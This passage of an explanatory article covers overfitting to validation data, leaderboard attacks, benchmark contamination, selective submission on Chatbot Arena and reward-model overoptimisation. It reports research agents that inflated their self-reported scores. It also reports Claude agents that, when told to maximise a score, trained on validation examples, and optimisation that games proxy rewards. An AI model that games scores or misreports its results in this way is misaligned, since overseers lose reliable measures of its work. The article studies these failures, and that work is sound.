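| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) instead of a simple linear model | 3.8 times as high |
| CatBoost (a similar tree method) instead of a simple linear model | 5 times as high |

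The odds of overtuning rose with search length at first, then levelled off. Searches that used accuracy overtuned less often than those that scored the predicted probabilities, but lost more of the gain when they did overtune. Methods that use earlier scores to decide what to try next overtuned slightly more often than random search, but their losses were smaller.

Tuning is still a reasonable choice, because overtuning measures the final model against the best earlier leader, which the team could not have identified from the validation scores. The risk of overtuning is greatest when a team with a few hundred examples tunes a flexible model on a single split.

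### AI research agents

AI research agents run a similar search, but they write the code for each candidate themselves. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested several agents on 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Each agent had 24 hours per competition to write programs, score them by five-fold cross-validation, revise the promising ones and submit the program with the best validation score. The submission's score on a hidden test set determined whether it would have won a medal.

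The researchers tracked one agent's medal rate hour by hour. It kept rising when calculated from validation scores, but levelled off and slipped slightly when calculated from test scores.

They then left the search unchanged but made the final choice by test score. Medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, a large gain given that the best agent won medals in about 47% of attempts. For two of the four agents, using test scores during the search as well didn't help further, so the whole loss from relying on validation scores came from the final choice. For the other two, which always built on the current best program, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the loss.

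Nobody can choose this way in practice, because the test answers are unknown. The 9 to 13 points are also an upper limit on what a better choice could gain, since the highest test score is partly due to luck. A more realistic option is to submit several programs where the rules allow it. Counting the best result among the top three programs by validation score added about 10 points, so good programs often ranked near the top without being first.

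Several of the same researchers later built a new agent to deal with the problem. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gives two causes for the gap. Agents reported their own scores, so they could raise a score without improving the program. They also used the same validation data to guide the search and to make the final choice, which favours programs that happen to suit those data. Bugs also sometimes inflated scores, and a program could win because it was scored on an easier random split than the others.

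The proposed remedy, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, splits the labelled data once and uses the same split for every program. The agent trains its models on 80% of the data. A separate system scores each program on another 10%, whose answers the agent never sees, and returns only the score to guide the search. The last 10% stays unused until the search is over, and is then used to choose which program to submit.

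The researchers tested this on 30 competitions and measured success by percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of entries the agent would have beaten.

| Evaluation | Average percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own programs | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report an improvement of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, somewhat less than the differences between these averages.

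Using separate data for the final choice made little difference. When the researchers chose the final program by its search score instead, it did almost as well, and test performance still kept rising over the 72 hours. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, choosing on unseen data should have given clearly better results. The researchers conclude that noisy, inconsistent scoring caused the earlier decline, though they expect that real overfitting could become a problem with more computing power. Their experiment introduced fixed splits, hidden answers and outside scoring together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from less noise and how much from agents no longer reporting their own scores.

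The result fits the fact that programs scored on the same items have many errors in common, and these shared errors can't affect which program is chosen. Errors are largely independent when programs are scored on different splits.

Bugs are a more serious problem, because they break the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. In one case, faulty evaluation code gave a perfect validation score whatever the data, so no correctly scored program could beat it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* analyses the general case, in which the score is the goal plus an independent error. Picking the best score from a very large number of candidates is safe if very large errors are extremely rare, as with a bell curve. When such errors are more common, the highest scores may come mostly from error, and the team should not pick from too many candidates.

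### Reducing the luck, and what it costs

The easiest precaution is to score every candidate, including the default, on the same items with the same code. More data or repeated cross-validation reduces the remaining noise, but five rounds of five-fold cross-validation requires training each candidate 25 times instead of once.

The next step is to keep separate data for the final choice. Suppose the team with the 82% default splits its 1,000 items in half, using 500 to find the best of the hundred new models and the other 500 to compare that model with the default. The new model's luck on the first 500 does not carry over to the second 500, so even with independent errors the default now wins about four times in five, instead of one in five.

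In that example, none of the new models was better, so a noisier search did no harm. When candidates differ in quality, giving up half the data can hurt. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Lévesque tuned one type of model on 118 datasets and found that holding back a separate selection set made the final models worse. A separate set is therefore most useful when data are plentiful or when the search might replace a trusted default.

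The team also needs an estimate of how well the chosen model will do, because the winning validation score is too optimistic. If the data are too scarce for a separate test set, the team can use *nested cross-validation*. The team sets aside one part of the data, runs the entire search on the rest, tests the winner on the part set aside, and repeats this for each part. With 100 candidates and five-fold cross-validation at both levels, this takes about 2,500 training runs, compared with 500 for the search alone.

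Sauer and colleagues point out two further drawbacks. Each round may choose different settings, so the result describes the search procedure rather than the model the team will use. The team must also be able to repeat the whole search exactly, which is hardly possible if someone tried options by hand without recording them.

Those informal trials count as candidates too. In a German project to predict the daily cost of palliative care, Sauer and colleagues examined five choices about preparing the data, such as how to group patients' ages. Each choice had two or four reasonable options, which makes at least 32 combinations before anyone adjusts the learning method.

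Shrinking the winner's score with the formula above takes almost no work. If the scores of 100 models have a variance of 2.6 and noise accounts for 1.6, real differences between the models account for the other 1.0, so λ is 1.0/2.6, or 0.38. If the models were scored on the same items, the team should subtract only the noise specific to each model, or it will shrink the scores too much.

If the team shrinks every score by the same fraction towards the same mean, the order does not change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the correction removes the bias but adds no information, so it may not lead to a better choice. The correction can change the choice when the team knows more about some candidates than others. For example, a default with a long record of 82% accuracy needs little shrinking, but the best of a hundred equally good newcomers shrinks from 83.2% back to 80%, so the team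 would choose the default.

A stricter approach is to set an acceptable error and an acceptable risk of being wrong, and keep only the settings that meet both. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) adds that the guarantee must cover all the selected settings together, because the chance that at least one passed by luck grows with their number. With little data, few settings may pass.

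Stopping the search early helps only modestly. In the example with independent errors, trying 50 equally good models instead of 100 lowers the winner's expected score by only about 0.3 points, and a shorter search may miss a model that is really better. Schneider and colleagues tested a rule that stops the search when further gains look small compared with the noise. Where overtuning occurred, the rule reduced its relative size by about a quarter, but they tested it only with five-fold cross-validation, which had already made overtuning fairly mild.

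## Using the same validation data many times

The letters company chose among forty versions that it had planned before seeing any scores. Engineers more often work step by step, scoring one version and using what they learn to design the next. Each new version then depends on the earlier scores, and therefore on the particular letters in the validation data. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse of data. In the worst case, it does far more damage than picking the best version from a fixed list.

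### Why the order of choices matters

Suppose a team scores k models on n examples and fixed all k models before seeing a score. Under a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one score is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large. If the team accepts a risk of δ, it can solve for the error:

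ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

With 400 models, 10,000 examples and a 5% risk, ε is 2.2 percentage points. Doubling the number of models, k, raises ε only to 2.3 points, because k appears inside a logarithm.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover a model that someone designed after seeing scores on the same data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how wrong such a model's score can be. They consider a competition that keeps the correct answers secret, scores each submitted list of answers and shows the results on a public leaderboard. Suppose there are 10,000 answers, each yes or no. A contestant who knows nothing about the task can proceed as follows:

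1. Submit 400 lists of random guesses. Each scores close to 50%, with a standard deviation of half a point.
2. Reverse every answer in the lists that scored below 50%. They now score above 50% by the same margin, and the 400 lists average 50.4%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer across the 400 lists, and submit the result.

On average, 201.6 of the 400 votes on a question are correct, with a standard deviation of 10. The final list, which takes the majority answer to each question, therefore scores about 56% on the leaderboard, but the same method would get 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which gives about 54.5%.

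When the gain is small, it is roughly √(k/n)/π, so it grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k. The table compares it with the gain from keeping the best of the random lists.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.4% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

Only the last submission in this attack depends on earlier scores. A contestant who adapts at every step can do even better. If the leaderboard shows exact scores, they can find all 10,000 answers in about 10,000 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises.

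### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

One defence is to reveal less with each score. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, works like this:

1. The host chooses a step size, such as half a point, and keeps a record of the contestant's best score.
2. The host scores each new submission privately.
3. If the new score beats the record by more than the step, the host publishes it, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the record.
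4. Otherwise the host just shows the old record again.

The random-guess attack now yields very little. The first list sets a record near 50%. Most later lists fail to beat the record, which gets harder to beat each time it rises, and the contestant can't tell which of the failed lists were slightly better than chance.

Blum and Hardt prove that the gap between the published best score and the true best is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the contestant chooses submissions. For k = 400 submissions and n = 10,000 answers, this is about 11 points before any constants, more than the attack gains. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the number of submissions is enormous.

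The Ladder did much better than this in practice. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 answers, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The published score was off by no more than would be expected from the luckiest single list. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. But the method keeps a separate record for each account, so a contestant with many accounts can get round it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data the host needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

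A data analyst often needs more than a best score, for instance to find out which of many variables go with the outcome. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a *reusable holdout* for this purpose. The analyst can study the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program, which handles each question in these steps:

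1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In step 2 the analyst learns only that the training answer was about right. In step 3 the noise hides the effect of any single example. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the amount of held-out data, as long as few of them count against the budget.

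Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. The held-out accuracy was too high because the analyst had already used the held-out data to choose the variables. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, which was the threshold. When the researchers made 20 of the variables slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. They used a lower threshold and added less noise than their proof requires, so these results are evidence that the method works in practice beyond what the theory guarantees.

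### What happened on heavily used benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same two public datasets for about ten years: ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten. If reusing the same data were as harmful as it can be in the worst case, much of the reported progress could have been unreal.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet (10,000 images) and CIFAR-10 (2,000 images), repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew images from the same sources and gave the labellers the same instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

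| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

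The better models tended to lose less accuracy on the new test sets. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them after years of results on the old images.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, several online workers had judged whether each photo showed its category. When the researchers built a test set from the photos that the most workers had selected, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test set. Choosing different correctly labelled photos could therefore change accuracy by about 14 points, enough to account for the whole drop. The results don't rule out that reuse inflated every model's original score by a similar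 amount, but that would not change the models' ranking.

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison. Kaggle divides the test data into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, used to choose the winners. The split is usually random, so neither part should be harder. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

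The researchers looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In 29 of these, the average difference between public and private scores was within about 2 points, and either score was equally likely to be the higher one. The other five had obvious problems. Three had a public or private test set of roughly 200 examples or fewer, one had recordings from only seven people, and one had a split that wasn't random. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically under 1 point. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

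Roelofs and colleagues deliberately did not study changes in rank, because when many contestants have nearly equal scores, a little noise can reshuffle them even if nobody has overfitted. They found that public scores were close to private ones, but a contestant in first place on the public leaderboard could still finish much lower.

Kaggle also gave contestants little reason to attack the leaderboard, since the prizes depended on the private scores. These results come from people who were trying to build good models, so they don't show that reuse is safe when someone gains from a high public score alone.

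### Why reuse did so little harm

There are several plausible explanations. Researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Their models also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the role of luck. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested another possible explanation, that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in very few words.

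The reasoning extends the earlier formula. Suppose the validation data can affect the final model only through a message, and the message comes from a list of M possibilities fixed in advance. Each message leads to one model, so at most M models could result, however many scores someone looked at along the way. The error is therefore at most

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

This is the formula for models fixed in advance, with M in place of k. A short message has few possible versions, so it can't carry much information about the quirks of the validation data.

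AI agents make it possible to test the idea because a fresh copy of an agent has no memory of earlier runs. The researchers gave copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus three roles. An *explorer* wrote and revised training code for up to several hundred rounds, using validation scores as feedback. A *compressor* then summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A *reproducer* built a model from only that summary and the training data. One 64-token summary for an image recognition task named the type of network, its layer sizes and a few training settings.

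Across eight datasets, the explorers set a new best validation score 41 times. With 32 tokens, the reproducers came within 5% of that score, or beat it, in 38 of those cases. Reproducers with a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. It did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers that end in a seventh improvement. For 5,000 validation examples, this limits the error in the seventh model's validation score to 4.7 points at 95% confidence. A tighter calculation for accuracy scores lowers the limit to 2.5 points or less in all five classification tasks. The actual gaps between validation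 scores and scores on fresh data ranged from 0 to 1.9 points.

The researchers also checked that the method fails when it should. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples, told them to maximise the score above all else, and in several tasks made the validation sets smaller or noisier. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

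The experiment is good evidence that ordinary agent strategies are compressible and that crude cheating is not. It is weaker evidence about people's past research, which it didn't examine. It also doesn't show whether the test would catch subtler overfitting, since the cheating agents typically trained directly on the validation examples.

The formal guarantee is narrower too, since in the first experiment it covers the reproducer's model but not the explorer's. It is also loose. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary and 50,000 validation examples, it still allows an error of about 6 points. It assumes that the agent knew nothing about the validation data beforehand, but Bertran and colleagues say they can't fully exclude that Claude saw some of these public datasets during training.

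### Leaked test items

That last problem is more serious for language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of web text. If the text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model can score well by recalling them. Researchers call this *contamination*. The Ladder doesn't help, because the information reaches the model through its training data, not its scores.

A recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that developers long used to compare coding models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an audit that led OpenAI to stop reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026. The auditors found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions without looking them up. They also examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently,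 and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. That figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked problems the model had trouble with. Leaked solutions raise scores, while faulty tests lower them.

A successor, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that isn't publicly available. At its release, leading models solved about 23% of its problems, compared with over 70% on the older set. Its tasks are also longer and harder, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from contamination. According to Landgrebe and Smith, a review of 55 studies found that no detection method works reliably across the different kinds of contamination.

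Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that artificial general intelligence is impossible, go too far when they use this evidence to dismiss benchmark results as a sign of progress towards it. A leaked problem makes a score hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the model would fail on a new problem. The practical solution is to test on material that was written after the model's training data were collected or has never been public. The letters company has an advantage because its customers' letters were never on the web.

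### Selective submission

A benchmark with constantly changing questions is harder to leak, but a company can still choose which results the public sees. In Chatbot Arena, users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model, taking into account the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the expected top rating by about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which doesn't fit that result.

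In a test of this on the real site, two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

If those margins are 95% intervals, luck alone would raise the best score among 20 identical versions by about 20 points. Most of the simulated 50-point gain must then come from differences that voters noticed between the versions. Private testing therefore helps developers partly by showing them what Arena's voters like, which may not be what other users need.

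Companies can also train on data they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to Arena's. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The companies with the most models and votes on the site collect the most data.

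The organisers disputed parts of the paper in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that the plot behind the 100-point claim had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. They also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, which together come close to the organisers' figure. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they have an interest in the outcome too.

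The organisers responded to criticism of private testing by saying that they publish a rating only for the model a company releases. According to The Decoder, they also denied that submitting more versions automatically brings an advantage. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this doesn't address the main complaint, which is that a company can choose the version with the highest rating and keep the others secret. The organisers would have a better case if the public rating used only votes cast after the choice, because luck in the private tests would then no longer raise the rating, but the company would still have picked the version that suited Arena's voters best.

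Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every result, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing everything would probably help more, because readers who know that a rating is the best of 27 can allow for that.

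## Deciding how hard to optimise

In the searches described so far, over-optimising a validation score usually lost a few points at most. With other proxies, the result can be far worse than not optimising at all. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through.

Suppose a language model can answer a question in three ways. A *reward model*, trained to predict human judgements, scores each answer. The score, called the reward, is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

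| Answer | How often the model gives it | Quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the model's answers, which makes reward look like a good proxy, but the worst answer, C, has the highest reward. A model that maximises reward without restraint therefore always gives C, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

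As developers optimise a proxy reward harder, quality rises at first and then falls. They usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength c, the best trade-off is to multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/c) and rescale the results to add up to 100%. A smaller c means more optimisation pressure.

| Penalty strength (c) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward | Average quality |
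|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B is gone, the only way to raise the reward is to replace A with C. Gaining the last 0.02 of reward removes more than half of the quality.

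This is the extremal effect. A and B make up 98% of the starting model's answers, so the high correlation mostly describes them and can't be relied on for C.

### Measuring where the peak is

Finding the peak requires measuring the goal at many levels of optimisation, and asking people to judge that many answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treating its judgements as the truth. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train much smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

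They optimised the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy reward is kept. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model itself, making answers with high proxy rewards more likely.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the probability of answer x after optimisation and Q(x) is its probability before, then

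KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the optimised model often gives answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, whatever the task. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the gain shrinks as the model moves further away. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and the curve correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

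The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147, or about 150 samples.

| Samples (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

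The curve is flat near its peak. Ten samples bring 83% of the possible gain, so a team that doesn't know exactly where the peak is can stop well short of it and lose only a modest part of the gain.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at the distance d where log d = α/β − 1, but α and β have to be fitted separately for each method. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so knowing a safe distance for one method is little help in choosing one for the other.

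Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal effect. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good in itself. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training data, and the extra length does not improve them. The researchers had seen this problem in other experiments.

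The gold model makes the measurement possible, but an experiment that treats the labeller's judgement as the truth can't detect the errors that arise when people prefer an answer that only looks right.

### What later experiments add

Some newer training methods learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. It measured the goal by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these results, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

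Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the gain in true reward is at most

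σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The gain can grow with √K until K reaches roughly log(pM), and beyond that point moving further from the starting model can't help. They therefore recommend setting K near log(pM). This is hard to apply directly, because p is a simplification that nobody can readily measure.

One experiment tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation, but log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The evidence that gains from extra data diminish quickly is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

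The theory explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. Its proof uses the best possible proxy, which gives each answer its expected true reward given the data. Optimising this proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues found therefore requires a proxy that either overrates some answers in a way the data could have corrected or fails on answers unlike those in the data.

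### When errors in the proxy do harm

Optimising a proxy harms the goal less often in simple mathematical models than Goodhart's law suggests. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, points out that if the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise, optimising the proxy harder still improves the goal on average under many different assumptions.

If a proxy's error is independent of the goal, options that score above any given threshold are, on average, at least as good as options picked at random, however the error is distributed. This is because a better option always has at least as good a chance of passing that threshold as a worse one.

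Errors in the proxy can make strong selection worse than moderate selection, depending on how often very large errors occur. An error has a *heavy tail* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns behave roughly like this, with occasional gains or losses many times the usual size.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens when someone keeps only options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold and raises that threshold without limit. The proof assumes that the proxy's error is independent of the goal and that the goal has a finite average.

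- If very large errors are rarer than any exponential would allow, as with a bell curve, and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average also rises without limit.
- If the error has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the goal's average ends up back where it was before selection.

In the heavy-tailed case, moderate selection helps, but the very highest scores come almost entirely from error.

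*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) suggests a rule of thumb for independent errors whose chance of exceeding x falls only as a power of x. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, the fraction of options selected should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.9 allows selecting about the top half, and 0.99 the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. When both the goal and the error follow bell curves, however, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until someone selects fewer than about one in 50 billion options. A user can't tell from the ordinary correlation which case applies, because it carries little information about the rare options at the extreme.

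Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two publicly available reward models. The rewards for ordinary generated text looked light-tailed, and an automated search for text with extreme rewards found none extreme enough to matter. This suggests that the models' errors are light-tailed too, although the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the goal. In Gans's example, the reward overrates the worst answer most, so optimisation ends below its starting point.

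Dependence between the proxy's error and true quality can cause trouble even when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard bell curve, and the proxy is exact except for mediocre options, with quality between −1 and 1, where it has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then nearly always belong to mediocre options with large positive errors. As selection gets stronger, the average quality of the selected options tends to 1, because the best of the mediocre options have the best chance of a very high score. Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, say the average tends to 0, but their point still holds, since without the error it would rise without limit.

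Majka and El-Mhamdi, whose benign, weak and strong cases the first section described, also allow the error to depend on the goal. In their benign case, where goal and error jointly follow bell curves with variances a > b and covariance c, the average goal above a high threshold m is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

This keeps rising with m. For bell curves, in fact, any proxy that correlates positively with the goal remains safe to push.

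In the strong case, the largest errors go with the lowest goal values, and the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. For one choice of the error's heavy tail, doubling a high threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter. A lighter tail makes the average goal fall faster, because an extreme error is then an even stronger sign of a very low goal. The results for independent errors would suggest the opposite. A user therefore needs to know which options have large errors, not just that such errors are rare.

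### Running out of free improvements

A proxy can also do harm without any random error, as in the earlier example of the library that measured only lending. *Constructing Goodhart* explains why the harm often begins only after a period of progress. Its example is the story of a Soviet factory that was judged by the number of nails it made, and so made tiny, useless ones. If a factory's mould wastes metal, a better mould may give both more nails and more useful ones. Well-run factories have usually made such improvements already, so they can make more nails only by giving up size or strength. Even then, the trade may be worthwhile if the factory was making too few nails.

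A comment on the essay gives a simple version. Someone wants to maximise x + y but can measure only x, and limited resources mean that x² + y² ≤ 2. Suppose they start at x = 0, y = 1 and increase x.

| Position | Proxy (x) | Goal (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Reaching the limit: (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Highest x: (1.41, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

An optimiser can increase x without reducing y until it reaches the limit. After that, every increase in x requires a cut in y, and the goal falls.

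*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same geometry applies to an AI agent. It describes the agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, giving later actions less weight. All possible behaviours form a many-sided shape, and each reward rises fastest in a particular direction. The angle θ between the directions for the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two disagree.

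If θ is less than 90°, an agent that starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction also raises its true reward. When it reaches a side, it has to turn and follow it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This risk increases as optimisation continues, because the path turns further from the proxy's direction.

The researchers tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so this pattern is common but not inevitable. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards and environments, so it is not an estimate of how often real projects go wrong.

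The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Suppose the agent's next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction may differ from the proxy's by up to θ, so the step might lower the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of distance, as a share of the largest possible gain, the agent should stop when this share falls below sin θ.

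In the example with x and y, θ is 45° and sin θ is 0.71. Moving straight towards higher x gives the full gain of 1 per unit of distance. At (1, 1), moving along the limit gives a gain of 0.71, which shrinks further along. The rule therefore stops at (1, 1), the best possible point.

If the goal had been x − y, it would also have been 45° from the proxy. Continuing to the highest x would then have raised the goal from 0 to 1.41, and stopping at (1, 1) would have missed that gain. The rule has to allow for both goals because the user doesn't know which is the true one.

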